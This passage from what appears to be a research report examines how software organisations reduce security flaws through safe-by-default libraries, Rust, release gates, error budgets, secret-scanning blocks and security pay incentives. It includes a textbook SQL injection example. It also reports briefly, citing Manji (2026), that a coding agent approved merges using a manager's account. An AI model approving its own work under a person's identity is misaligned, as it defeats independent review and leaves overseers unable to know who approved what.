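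Much of this gap could come from comparing an average with a median, since a few flaws that stay open for a decade raise the average a lot but barely change the median. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) found that the average time to resolve an issue in the open-source Apache projects was 10.7 times the median. The starting point also matters, because the 34 days run from when someone reported the flaw, and a count from when the flaw entered the code would include years when nobody knew about it. The typical known flaw may well be fixed within weeks, while a minority stay open for years.

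### Timing, precision, ownership or time

No study has varied these four things one at a time, but Facebook's and Google's attempts differ in informative ways.

| Attempt | When developers heard | What else mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer, nightly list | After the code was in use | Few false alarms, but the team had to guess the owner | Almost none fixed |
| Infer, code review | During review | Few false alarms, sent to the author | Over 70% fixed |
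| FindBugs, company-wide week | After the code joined the codebase | Engineers had time set aside | 16% of reviewed warnings fixed |
| FindBugs, code review | During review | Too many false alarms | Google dropped it |
| Google's ready-made corrections | After the code joined the codebase | A program did the work and found the owner | Teams eventually approved all |

Checking early seems to help most with new flaws, probably in large part because it makes clear who is responsible. The author still has the code open and needs a colleague's approval anyway, so one more correction takes little extra effort. But early timing can't make up for an imprecise tool, as Google learned from FindBugs, and precision alone wasn't enough to get the problems on Infer's nightly list fixed.

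For old flaws, the time available to fix them probably matters more. Stucke studied 2,000 issues from Apache and 2,000 from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. About 94% of the Apache issues and nearly all the Mozilla ones joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as those in shrinking queues. When two Apache queues went from growing to shrinking, resolution times fell by 90 to 116 days compared with similar queues that didn't change.

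A team in that position can't catch up by finding problems sooner. If it finds 12 flaws a month and fixes 10, its backlog grows by 24 a year. If a better scanner finds 15 a month, the backlog grows by 60 a year.

Sorting the list helps only if people follow the order. At Apache, an issue's priority label predicted whether it would be resolved quickly about as well as chance. Yet in Stucke's simulation, doing the most severe work first cut critical issues' waiting time by 227 days at Apache and 59 at Mozilla, with no extra staff. In another of Stucke's models, reserving about a quarter of Apache's working capacity for critical issues brought their average resolution time to an estimated 137.5 days, compared with an observed average of 265.

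Spare time in one team doesn't always help another. Across five organisations, Stucke estimated how much additional critical work teams could handle if they borrowed colleagues with the right expertise. The gain ranged from nothing to 85 percentage points, depending on whether such colleagues existed and had time. Most of the issues analysed were ordinary bugs and requests rather than vulnerabilities. Nobody has tried the reserved quarter in practice.

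## What happens when the safe choice is the default?

When the easiest way to write code is also the safe way, the flaws it prevents become rare in new code. Google's web applications and its Android phone software are well-documented examples. Google's own staff counted the flaws and nobody ran a randomised trial, but the falls are large and have lasted for years. No study of secure-coding training has shown such large and lasting falls. Safe defaults also help with growing backlogs, because they prevent flaws that someone would otherwise have to find time to fix.

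### Keeping user input out of a database command

Suppose a web page looks up a customer's email address by name. The program writes a command in SQL, the language that most databases use, and puts whatever the user typed between quotation marks. If someone types "sam", the command is

`SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = 'sam'`

and the database returns Sam's address. An attacker might type `x' OR '1'='1` instead, which produces

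`SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database reads the rest of the attacker's text as part of the command. It looks for customers who are called x or for whom 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every customer's address. Developers call this attack SQL injection.

The usual advice is to send the database a command with a blank in it and send the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as an instruction. This works only if developers do it every time. Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, estimates that developers of a typical application face hundreds or even thousands of situations where they could introduce an injection flaw or a similar error. If a program has 1,000 database queries and developers get each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all are safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,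 or about 37%. A course that halved the error rate would raise that to 61%. Reviewers and testers would catch some mistakes, but in large projects they miss some too.

Kern, a security engineer at Google, recommends starting from an invariant, a property that must always hold, even when someone makes a mistake or attacks the system. In one of his examples, an extension cord with a plug at each end would carry electricity, but anyone who connected it to the wall first would expose live prongs at the other end. A label telling people to connect the appliance first probably wouldn't prevent many shocks. Replacing one plug with a socket prevents these shocks, whatever order people connect things in.

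For database queries, the invariant is that a command must consist only of trusted text, and untrusted values must travel separately. This must hold everywhere the code sends a command, in every state the program could be in and for every input from outside. A team that follows the advice in 999 places and forgets it in one has broken the invariant.

Google enforced this by changing its database library, the shared code its applications use to send queries. The library used to accept any text as a command, but now it accepts only values of a type called TrustedSqlString. A type is a label the compiler uses to identify a kind of data. Only a few functions can create a TrustedSqlString, and security experts review them. These functions build the command from trusted pieces, such as text the developer wrote in the program itself.

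Text that a user types into a form has the type of ordinary text. If a developer pastes it into a query, the result has the wrong type and the program won't compile. The developer then has to send the text separately, which is the recommended practice, even if they have never heard the advice or have forgotten it. Reviewers no longer need to check every query for injection and can concentrate on the library and a few exceptions.

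A standard login component that locks after too many wrong guesses works in much the same way, because no product owner has to choose between adding the lock and adding a "keep me logged in" box.

### Injection flaws before and after

Google began changing its database libraries in 2013. In its progress report on the CISA pledge, Google says it had seen no SQL injection flaws over the past decade in the hundreds of applications that use those libraries. Google gives no earlier count, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

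Better figures exist for cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets code to run in another person's browser. For example, an attacker on a photo-sharing site could hide a script in an album title and invite a victim to view the album. If the site doesn't make the title safe before displaying it, the victim's browser runs the script, which can do anything on the site that the victim can do. Google's remedy resembles the one for databases. Its page-building tools treat text as something to display, never as code, unless its type shows that a trusted function has made it safe.

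*Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) gives counts for two large applications. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) adds a third product and counts only XSS flaws that arise in code running in the browser.

| Google product | XSS flaws before | XSS flaws later |
|---|---|---|
| Large application that switched in early 2013 | 31 in 2012 | 4 in the year to mid-2014 |
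| Large application, still switching in 2014 | 21 in 2012 | 9 in the year to mid-2014 |
| Product with a few dozen interface developers | 10 in the year before switching | 2 during the year of switching, 1 in the year after |

Kern describes the 2014 counts as anecdotal, because the size of the code and developers' security education could also affect them. The third product was an early adopter, and its team may have been unusually careful or had an unusually bad year beforehand. None of these comparisons includes a similar product that didn't switch.

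Later results cover many more products. PortSwigger's *Internal deployment has nullified elusive, complex threat since 2019* reports that Google added a related protection to more than 130 services, and that its engineers found no browser-side XSS in them afterwards. According to Google, by 2024 hundreds of complex applications built on its safe frameworks had together averaged less than one XSS report a year for three years. Google pays outsiders to report flaws, so the low number of reports is unlikely to be due to a lack of people looking.

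The most convincing evidence comes from comparing old and new code. When Google made the new rules compulsory in 2018, it exempted existing code that broke them. Over the next two years or so, Wang and colleagues found that browser-side XSS made up a shrinking share of the serious flaws outsiders reported. Meanwhile, a growing share of the remaining XSS flaws came from the exempted code, even though the amount of that code was falling. If some other security measure had caused the whole decline, it should have helped old and new code alike. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders had more time to examine the old code, but it suggests that the new rules made a difference.

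Kern himself had given the traditional advice to train developers and review their code. *Securing the Tangled Web* acknowledges that this "certainly helps reduce the incidence of XSS", but concludes that it can't make a complex application reliably free of such flaws. So training can reduce flaws and still leave far more of them than a safe default does.

### Android's move to Rust

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or change memory that it shouldn't touch. For instance, a program might write past the end of a list, or keep using memory after releasing it. The programming languages C and C++ leave developers to avoid these mistakes. In a large program, one developer may release memory that a colleague's code still needs, without knowing that the other code exists. Rust, a newer language that is used for similar work, has a compiler that checks for such mistakes and rejects the program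 if it finds one.

Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). The number of these flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, so their share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. These figures may already be out of date, since Android's November 2026 update alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

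Surprisingly, the decline happened while most of Android's code was still in the older languages. In a 2024 blog post, Google explains this by the way flaws disappear as code ages. People gradually find and fix them, so most of the flaws are in code that is new or recently changed. If the average flaw lasts *λ* years and flaws disappear at a steady rate, the fraction left after *t* years is

*e*^(−*t*/*λ*).

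Google's simulation uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. After five years, *e*⁻² or about 14% of the original flaws remain, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes that an independent study found, the difference is 3.4 times. A company can therefore greatly reduce its flaws by changing only how it writes new code. In the simulation, vulnerabilities fell even while total unsafe code grew.

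Rust may not account for all of the improvement. Google was also making its C and C++ code safer during these years, and says this may be why the results were even better than its simulation predicted.

### How much safer, and how much faster

Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 such vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code historically. The flaw was in an image-processing library, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's standard memory allocator would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

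The estimate is based on only one flaw, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. If flaws occur independently, finding one is compatible with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 (95% confidence interval). The upper end would mean 1.1 flaws per million lines, still about 900 times fewer than in C and C++.

More importantly, Android's C++ code is older than its Rust code. People have spent much longer looking for flaws in it, and some flaws in the Rust code may still be undiscovered. Google's engineers also chose what to write in Rust, and may have left some of the most error-prone work in C++. Even if nine out of ten flaws in the Rust code were still undiscovered, its density would be 2 per million lines, or 500 times lower than that of the C++ code. The exact ratio is very uncertain, but the Rust code would need to have an enormous number of undiscovered flaws to do as badly as the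 C++.

Vander Stoep also compares how quickly and smoothly the work went.

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before approval, for changes of similar size | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Rollbacks, for medium and large changes | About a quarter as many |

A rollback removes a change from the shared code, usually because the change broke something. Rollbacks create extra work for other teams as well as for the author. If Rust changes had passed review faster only because reviewers were less careful, one would expect more rollbacks.

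To make the comparison fairer, Google grouped changes by size and counted only those by Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. But developers who were keen to use Rust may still have been better programmers, or may have made most of the Rust changes. The code could differ too, since a new Rust component is often easier to change safely than a C++ component that people have been patching for 15 years. Comparing the same developers on similar tasks in both languages would help separate these effects. The difference in rollbacks is large enough that Rust probably explains some of it, but the 25% difference in review time could come entirely from which people and projects used Rust.

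### Why it holds up under pressure

Most of the methods covered so far require a developer to give security time or attention that could go to a feature. A safe library largely removes that choice, because the developer gets the safe version while building the feature. In the two-task model, it no longer matters much that managers can't see the safety work. The developer doesn't have to notice the problem either. If someone hurrying to finish before a release overlooks an injection flaw, the compiler will still reject the code.

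Hurry can even make the safe choice more likely. At Google, a developer who wants to use a forbidden function has to ask a security expert for an exemption, and using the safe function is usually quicker. From October 2018 to February 2019, the experts received fewer than eight requests a week, in a company with tens of thousands of web developers. After an initial campaign ended, developers asked roughly one question a week about the new functions, while submitting about 10,000 changes a week to the kind of code the rules covered.

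This depended on making the safe functions convenient. When the compiler rejects code, it suggests a replacement along with the error where possible. The security team collects complaints and revises the functions that developers find awkward. Because the rules apply while the developer is still writing, they also avoid the delays of the review-time warnings discussed earlier.

Strictly speaking, a compiler error is also a gate, since it stops the developer from going further. Unlike most release gates, it takes effect within minutes, and the developer can usually fix it alone.

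Switching to the safe tools took much longer than using them. Cleaning up most of the old code in the third product in the table of XSS flaws took about a year. Rust's advantage in review time grew between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to growing expertise. A team that has just adopted the language may therefore see less benefit. Neither case shows that engineers would keep using a safe default that slowed them down. Google's older protections against memory flaws often had continuing drawbacks that put security in conflict with other goals.

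### What a default can't do

Somebody has to pay for the shared tools before any team can benefit from them. Google could spread the cost over thousands of developers, and Wang and colleagues list other features of the company that kept it low. All code goes through review, nearly all of it is in one place, designated people must approve changes to certain files, and everyone uses the same compiler. Small companies, some of which don't even review code, can still use Rust and the safe libraries Google has published for free, but they may have nobody to enforce the rules or judge requests for exceptions.

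Old code also remains. At the end of 2020, Google still exempted some of its JavaScript files from at least one XSS check, though these made up less than 1% of more than a million files. AI may make such code easier to replace. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite giflib, an image library, from C into Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version was as fast as the old one, but people still had to oversee the translation.

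Developers sometimes have good reason to bypass the safe default. An operating system has to control hardware directly, for example, and the Rust compiler can't check all of that. Rust lets developers mark such code as "unsafe", and about 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. At the historical rate for C and C++, those roughly 200,000 lines would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. Google had found one, the near miss, which suggests that even unsafe Rust is much safer than the code it replaces. Vander Stoep points out that the mark leaves most of Rust's checks on and that reviewers look at this code more closely.

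Flaws in the shared tools are more worrying, because they can affect people who follow all the rules. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI-powered scanner to find several memory-safety flaws in the code that comes with Rust, some of which could affect programs written entirely in the safe part of the language. In December 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a compiler flaw that let safe code read memory the program had already freed (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). But experts can examine shared tools intensively, and one repair helps every program that adopts the new version.

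This kind of enforcement works only for properties that someone can state precisely. "No user input in the command" is precise enough for a compiler to check. Deciding who should be allowed to see or change something is harder. The AI-written profile page described earlier, for example, would have let anyone edit anyone else's profile. A framework can require every request to pass a permission check, and Kern recommends building one that does. But somebody still has to write the rule that people may edit only their own profiles, and the framework will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. A goal like "the model behaves as intended" is vaguer still, which limits how much of this approach could transfer directly to alignment work.

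Safe defaults also leave some need for training and appeals. After the near miss, Google began preparing a new section on writing unsafe code responsibly for its Rust course. When it introduced the XSS rules, it ran a three-week awareness campaign in October 2018. Engineers across the company repaired old code and asked the security team many questions. Unlike a general appeal to care about security, the campaign gave people specific code to fix and experts to help them. Training for the exceptions can go into much more depth than a course for everyone, because far fewer developers need it.

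## Do release gates hold when a deadline is near?

Gates tend to hold when the people facing the deadline can't waive them alone. At one small company, about a quarter of changes met the approval rule while administrators could skip it, and all changes met it once nobody could skip it. At a much larger company, developers bypassed just over half of the blocks meant to keep passwords out of code, although many of those blocks were false alarms. No study seems to have tested whether engineers skip gates more often just before a deadline, so the evidence on deadlines is indirect.

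### The parts of a gate

Google's compiler rules rarely delay anyone for long, but a gate just before a release can hold up weeks of work, so the gate's design matters more.

Suppose the criterion for releasing a login page is that it locks accounts after ten wrong guesses. Someone or something has to check this, in this case a test that makes ten wrong guesses and then tries the right password. The company also has to decide who may grant a waiver, perhaps the head of security, and what to record about it, such as the reason, who approved it and the date by which the team must add the lock.

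*Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration* (2026) describes an organisation that ran static analysis overnight for a few months and then turned it into a gate with numerical criteria. The gate rejects any code change that would introduce more than one flaw of the most serious grade, or more than two of the grade below.

An automatic block like this applies the same rule at any time, whoever is waiting for the release. But like a compiler rule, it needs a precise criterion. A committee, or reviewers like those who carried out Microsoft's final security reviews, can also judge whether a design makes sense. That takes longer, and a product manager with an impatient customer can try to persuade them to approve the release.

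### Google's error budget

Google has a well-known rule for deciding when a team must stop releasing features. It begins with a target for how reliable a service should be. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a speaker from Google explains that 100% is the wrong target for almost everything, because each further improvement costs more and slows the team down. If the target is 99.9%, the service may be down for 0.1% of the time. Over 30 days, that is

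30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes.

A team can use this allowance, called the error budget, for risky releases. When it runs out, releases stop until the service is reliable enough again.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) allows a sample game service 40.3 minutes of downtime, counted over the previous four weeks. If the service is down for 20 minutes on day 1, 12 minutes on day 12 and 10 minutes on day 20, the total reaches 42 minutes and releases stop. If there are no more outages, releases can resume about nine days later, when the first outage is more than four weeks old. A single 45-minute outage would stop them for about four weeks.

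According to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so stopping releases should help. It also gives the team time for repairs. The policy allows exceptions to the freeze only for security fixes and for problems so urgent that everyone drops what they are doing, not for an important customer or a promised date.

During the freeze, the team must work on reliability if its own code or a mistake in its procedures used up the budget. It may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network failure, or another team's service, provided that team has already stopped its own releases. If people disagree about the calculation or what should happen next, the chief technology officer decides.

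Without a rule agreed in advance, an engineer worried about a release has to argue for delay while a customer is waiting. The engineer will often lose, because the delay is certain and the outage is only possible. With an error budget, the two sides agree on the rule months earlier, when neither knows whose release it will stop. At the deadline they only need to check whether the budget is spent, and if it is, the person who wants to ship has to ask for an exception.

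The rule also changes the incentives in the two-task model. A team that neglects reliability eventually can't release features, so reliability becomes valuable even to someone who cares only about features.

Google Cloud (2018) calls the freeze a last resort and suggests ways to avoid it, such as agreeing to spend a larger share of each sprint on reliability. These sources are Google's own descriptions of how the method should work. They don't show how often teams actually stopped releasing, or whether their services became more reliable than similar services without the rule.

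Error budgets would be harder to apply to security than to reliability. An outage counts against the budget immediately, but a login page that allows unlimited password guesses can run without an outage for years before an attacker notices. A security version would have to count something else, such as the number of days that serious known flaws remain unfixed.

### Blocking leaked passwords and keys

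Much better data exist for a small gate that developers meet in daily work. Programs often need a password or a digital key to use another service, and developers sometimes leave these "secrets" in the code. Anyone who can read the code can then use them. Deleting a secret later still leaves it in the project's history, so the team also has to cancel and replace it.

In April 2022, GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, introduced a block on uploads that contain secrets. When a developer uploads code, a program looks for text that matches known types of secret and stops the upload if it finds any. According to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023), developers who used the block had prevented 17,000 potential leaks by May 2023. GitHub made the block the default for public projects in February 2024 (*Keeping secrets out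 of public repositories*, 2024). GitHub reported that by April 2025 the block had stopped "millions" of secrets in those projects.

The two periods were about equally long, so making the block the default seems to have increased its use enormously. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, though, because the earlier one covers only paying customers who had chosen to use the block, and the later one may include secrets that developers uploaded anyway.

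Leaks remained very common, with GitHub counting more than 39 million in 2024. GitGuardian, which sells a competing tool, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that 28.65 million new secrets appeared in public code in 2025, up 34% from a revised 2024 total of about 21 million. Using the 23.8 million it originally published for 2024, the rise would be 21%. Public code changes grew by 43% in the same year, so leaks per change fell on either count. GitGuardian thinks GitHub's block partly explains why the number of secrets per project has stayed stable.

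GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) reports that GitHub's block reduced leaks of some keys but had no effect on leaks of passwords for the databases MySQL and MongoDB. Those passwords have no standard format for the block to recognise. If developers had simply become more careful, leaks of database passwords should have fallen too. GitGuardian benefits from pointing out gaps in GitHub's product, so its statement that the block works for some keys is more believable. The block also lags behind new services. In 2025 GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for the AI company DeepSeek.

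### How often developers bypass the block

GitHub lets developers bypass push protection because they may, for example, need to fix an outage quickly. According to GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations*, anyone who can change the project's code can do this by default, as long as they choose a reason. GitHub opens an alert if they pick "I'll fix it later", but creates an already closed alert if they call the warning a false alarm. An organisation can instead require a designated reviewer to approve each bypass.

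GitHub's April 2025 account doesn't include a bypass rate. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) has the most detailed figures, from a similar block at a US software company with more than 1,000 developers. Developers there responded to about 142,000 warnings between June 2019 and May 2020.

| What the developer did | Share of warnings |
|---|---|
| Removed the suspected secret | 26.2% |
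| Gave up on the upload or left out the file | 22.4% |
| Bypassed the block once | 44.2% |
| Switched off the warning permanently for that piece of text | 7.2% |

Developers bypassed 51.4% of the warnings. The researchers asked 451 people who had bypassed one in the previous week why they did it, and 113 replied. Fifty said the flagged text wasn't a real secret, and seven said it had already been in the code. Another 41 said it was a real secret; 16 of them had since removed it, nine planned to, and 16 meant to leave it there. The other 15 respondents answered in their own words.

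Most developers who deliberately left a secret in place said it was only for testing or protected nothing valuable. Rahman and colleagues think developers underestimate the risk, because attackers can use a minor secret to get into one system and then move on to more important ones.

Three people said that removing the secret would have put a deadline at risk. The survey offered this answer only to the nine people who planned to remove the secret later, so three is a large share of a tiny group, and the low count doesn't show that deadlines rarely matter.

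Effort probably mattered too. Developers who removed a secret needed 6.6 upload attempts on average, compared with 2.6 for those who used a one-time bypass. With Google's forbidden functions, by contrast, the safe route was usually quicker.

Rahman and colleagues combine the two sources to estimate that about 7% of all warnings involved a real secret that the developer meant to leave in the code. That is much less alarming than 51.4%, but the estimate depends on developers' own judgement of what was real, and three-quarters of the people invited didn't answer. Some of the text that developers removed may also have been harmless, so nobody knows how many real secrets the block kept out.

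### Failed checks and missing approvals

Developers also merge changes (add them to the shared code) after an automatic check has failed. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 6,819 changes that coding agents wrote and open-source projects accepted, and compared the projects' most active contributors with everyone else.

| State of the checks at merging | Most active contributors | Other contributors |
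|---|---|---|
| Some checks had failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| No checks had run | 11.2% | 19.1% |

In one case, a developer told the agent that the tests were failing, the agent twice failed to fix its code, and the developer eventually merged the change with two checks still failing. Not all of these merges broke a rule, because a failed check blocks a merge only if the project has made that check compulsory. Some failures are also unrelated to the change.

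*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how much enforcing a rule can matter. Manji leads a team of three engineers at a London start-up where coding agents do much of the work. The company's rule was that someone other than the author must approve each change and the tests must pass first. While administrators could skip the rule, 103 of 391 merges met it. From 3 October 2026 nobody skipped it, and all 263 merges into the main code met it.

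In the week before that, the team had suspended the rule for individual changes, mostly during an urgent security repair. Seventeen changes went through without meeting it. Colleagues approved 13 of them afterwards, and nobody ever approved the other four.

Even the perfect record from October is less reassuring than it looks, because for 71 of the 263 merges the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. Manji made some of these decisions and left the others to the agent, but nobody recorded which. This is one manager's account of a tiny company over a few weeks in which much else changed. Still, it shows that a gate can work as designed without a second person looking at the code.

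### How gates stop working

People learn to bypass a gate that raises false alarms. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, by Basak, Cox and colleagues, found that tools for detecting secrets produce many false alarms. GitHub's tool did best, with 75% of its warnings correct, and the next best reached 46%. A developer who has rightly dismissed several warnings may not look closely at the next one, especially on the evening before a release.

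Waivers can also become routine. If the head of security approves every request within a minute, the team soon treats the request as one more form to fill in. An approval can hide an objection. At Manji's company, a reviewer approved two changes on the condition that the team first fix a misleading figure. The system recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went in without the fix.

A gatekeeper also needs some independence from the person with the deadline. A security reviewer whose manager has promised a release by Friday risks a poor performance review by blocking the release. The error-budget policy sends disputes to the CTO, who also wants the release but has to answer for outages. No study seems to have tested how much a gatekeeper's place in the hierarchy matters, so this is mainly an argument from incentives.

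Finally, people can reshape their work to avoid the check. The static-analysis gate described earlier allows one flaw of the most serious grade per change, so an engineer with two such flaws could split the work into two changes and get both through. Thurgood's policy addresses a similar problem by requiring a team to work on reliability if it stayed within its budget only because it wrongly classified errors as not counting against it.

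### What a waiver is still good for

A gate that people often waive may still be worth having. Somebody has to put their name to releasing the page without the lock, instead of quietly putting the lock off. That person may think harder about the decision, and others can later ask why they agreed.

A record of bypasses helps only if someone reads it. GitHub's *Push protection metrics* shows how organisations can see where people bypass the block most and what reasons they give. But according to GitHub's *About push protection*, the default protection for individual users creates no alert after a bypass unless the project has its own protection switched on. The company that Rahman and colleagues studied ran further scans after every bypass, and its policy required teams to cancel exposed secrets within a set time. The researchers recommend these further scans to other companies, although they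 didn't measure how many secrets the scans caught.

Giving the decision to a central security team also has drawbacks. Nägele (2025), in *Information Security in Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, draws on interviews, a survey and earlier research to describe the conflict between central security rules and teams that expect to organise their own work. This conflict leads to delays, higher costs, unhappy employees and clashes between departments. A security team that can stop a release but doesn't have to meet the deadline has little reason to consider the effects of a delay.

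Nägele proposes giving teams more freedom as they become better at building secure software, but acknowledges that the proposal needs more testing in real organisations. An error budget similarly lets a team with a reliable service keep releasing. In the bypass data, 20% of the developers who had received a warning were responsible for 85% of the suspected secrets that got through, so closer control of a few people might prevent many of these cases. However, those developers may just have handled more files that contain passwords.

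## Do measurement and pay change what engineers work on?

Measuring and rewarding security can direct a lot of effort towards it, but there is little evidence that this makes software safer. In a 2026 experiment, student teams with a security bonus had fewer flagged problems per line of code, but they were already ahead before they could earn the bonus. Microsoft has tied pay to security since 2024 and put an enormous amount of staff time into it, yet most of its published results describe work completed rather than attacks prevented.

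The two-task model suggests rewarding security as well as features, but an employer first needs a good measure of security, which is hard to find.

### A bonus for cleaner code

In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward on 84 software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. The students spent a semester in 14 teams, building multiplayer board or card games for Android phones. Each team wrote an app for the players' phones (the front-end) and a server program to connect the players (the back-end).

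Every student could earn 200 ordinary points and up to 20 bonus points, enough to raise the final mark by a full grade. The bonus depended on a general code-quality scanner for the six control teams and on three security scanners for the other eight. The grading scheme was otherwise identical, and both groups saw the results from all the scanners, so the control teams also knew about their security problems. The first of the three sprints carried no bonus and served as the baseline.

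The main outcome was issue density, the number of issues the security scanners flagged per thousand lines of code. The median was 50 for the teams with the security bonus and 80 for the control teams. In a regression comparing the two groups, average density was about 30% lower with the security bonus (p = 0.034).

The gap between front-ends and back-ends was more striking. Back-ends had far fewer issues per line, and the security-bonus teams' back-ends had almost none after the second and third sprints. Rass and colleagues suggest that teams worked harder on the back-end because the whole game depends on it.

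The choice of scanners may explain much of this gap. All the front-ends were written in Kotlin, while 11 of the 14 back-ends were in Java. One of the three scanners, Detekt, is a general code-quality tool for Kotlin. In an earlier trial on four student projects, it produced 139 of the 187 warnings, all but three of them in the two Kotlin projects. Rass and colleagues knew that some warnings had nothing to do with security, but counted them because poor code can lead to vulnerabilities later.

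### Earning points without fixing anything

The security bonus depended on how a team's density changed between sprints. Dividing the new density by the old one gives a ratio, and a team earned

10 × (1 − ratio)

points, rounded to a whole number, or nothing if the ratio was 1 or more.

Suppose the login team has 40 issues in 20,000 lines of code, or 2 per thousand. It adds 5,000 clean lines and fixes none of the old issues. The density falls to 1.6 per thousand, which is 0.8 of the old density, so the team earns 2 points. A team that wrote no new code and fixed eight of its 40 issues would earn the same. If the 5,000 new lines contained five issues, the team would still earn 1 point, even though the product would have more issues than before.

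The formula also rewards improvement rather than good code. A team that goes from 10 issues per thousand lines to 5 earns 5 points, while a team that stays at 1 per thousand earns nothing. Students could earn points by planting issues early and removing them later. Rass and colleagues saw no obvious sign of this in the projects' histories, but they had not told the students the exact formula, only that better scanner results would earn points and that removing every issue would earn the full bonus. Engineers whose pay depended on a formula would probably insist on seeing it.

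An employer could count fixes instead, so that new code wouldn't dilute the score. But that would make planting issues more profitable, because engineers would add to their count each time they removed an issue they had planted.

Rass and colleagues write in their summary that the amount of code grew similarly in both groups, but in their detailed analysis they found that it grew more in the security-bonus teams. This doesn't show that those teams padded their code, because they were also larger, averaging 6.5 members to the control teams' 5.3.

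### A lead that came before the bonus

The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.28) once Rass and colleagues controlled for the sprint and for whether the code was front-end or back-end. The estimated gap was about as large as before but much less certain. The gap was already present in the first sprint and hardly changed afterwards.

Converting the study's regression coefficients back into averages makes this easier to see.

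| Average per team | Control, sprint 1 | Security bonus, sprint 1 | Control, sprint 3 | Security bonus, sprint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end issues | 56 | 18 | 198 | 53 |
| Back-end issues per 1,000 lines | 105 | 26 | 56 | 10 |
| Front-end issues | 157 | 86 | 365 | 503 |
| Front-end issues per 1,000 lines | 217 | 102 | 113 | 87 |

In the back-ends, the density of flagged issues fell by 62% with the security bonus and 47% without it. In the front-ends, it fell by only 15% with the bonus and 48% without it. The security-bonus teams' front-ends ended up with more flagged issues than the control teams', and their density was lower only because they had 79% more code. A few teams with very high counts pull these averages up, so the exact numbers matter less than the lack of a consistent improvement with the bonus.

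The students knew from the start that a security bonus was coming, which could have made them careful even in the first sprint. But a team that wanted to show improvement later had no reason to do well at the beginning. Some of the gap could also come from an instructor who cared about security. The researchers assigned bonus schemes to whole course sections, there were only four sections, and only one instructor taught under both schemes.

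Rass and colleagues also cite the higher average ratio for back-ends with the security bonus (4.9, versus 2.7 without it) as a sign of greater effort. But by their definition, a ratio above 1 means that density went up, so the higher ratio suggests the opposite. It isn't strong evidence of harm, because the difference was not significant and a team that goes from almost no issues to a few can have a very large ratio.

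The experiment shows that a company can automate this kind of measurement and attach a reward to it. It is unclear whether the reward made the code safer, because the bonus was based on the same scanners that measured the result, and nobody tried to break into the games.

### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

The largest industrial attempt to reward security work followed two break-ins at Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the first. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a digital key that let them forge login tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off. It learned of the break-in only when the US State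 Department noticed something odd.

The second began that November, when Russian hackers got into the email accounts of Microsoft's senior leaders. According to UC Today's *Microsoft Links Security Goals With Exec Comp In Major Overhaul*, the company took nearly two months to notice.

The review board blamed decisions at Microsoft that gave security investment and risk management too low a priority. It recommended that the chief executive hold senior officers accountable for a plan with specific dates. It also advised Microsoft to consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially, so that the two would not compete for staff.

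Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) records that in May 2024 the company expanded the programme and promised to put security "over all other features". Senior executives would review progress every week and the company's directors every quarter. HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024) reports that from July 2024, security made up a third of the individual evaluation behind each senior leader's bonus. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* adds that every employee now has a security priority tied to performance reviews. For an engineer, the weight of that priority relative to shipped features is the important detail.

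### How much of the pay depends on security

A third of an evaluation is a small share of an executive's pay. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), security determined 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's target cash bonus for the year to June 2025. The directors scored his security work at 140% of target, which was worth about $1.05 million of his $9.56 million bonus.

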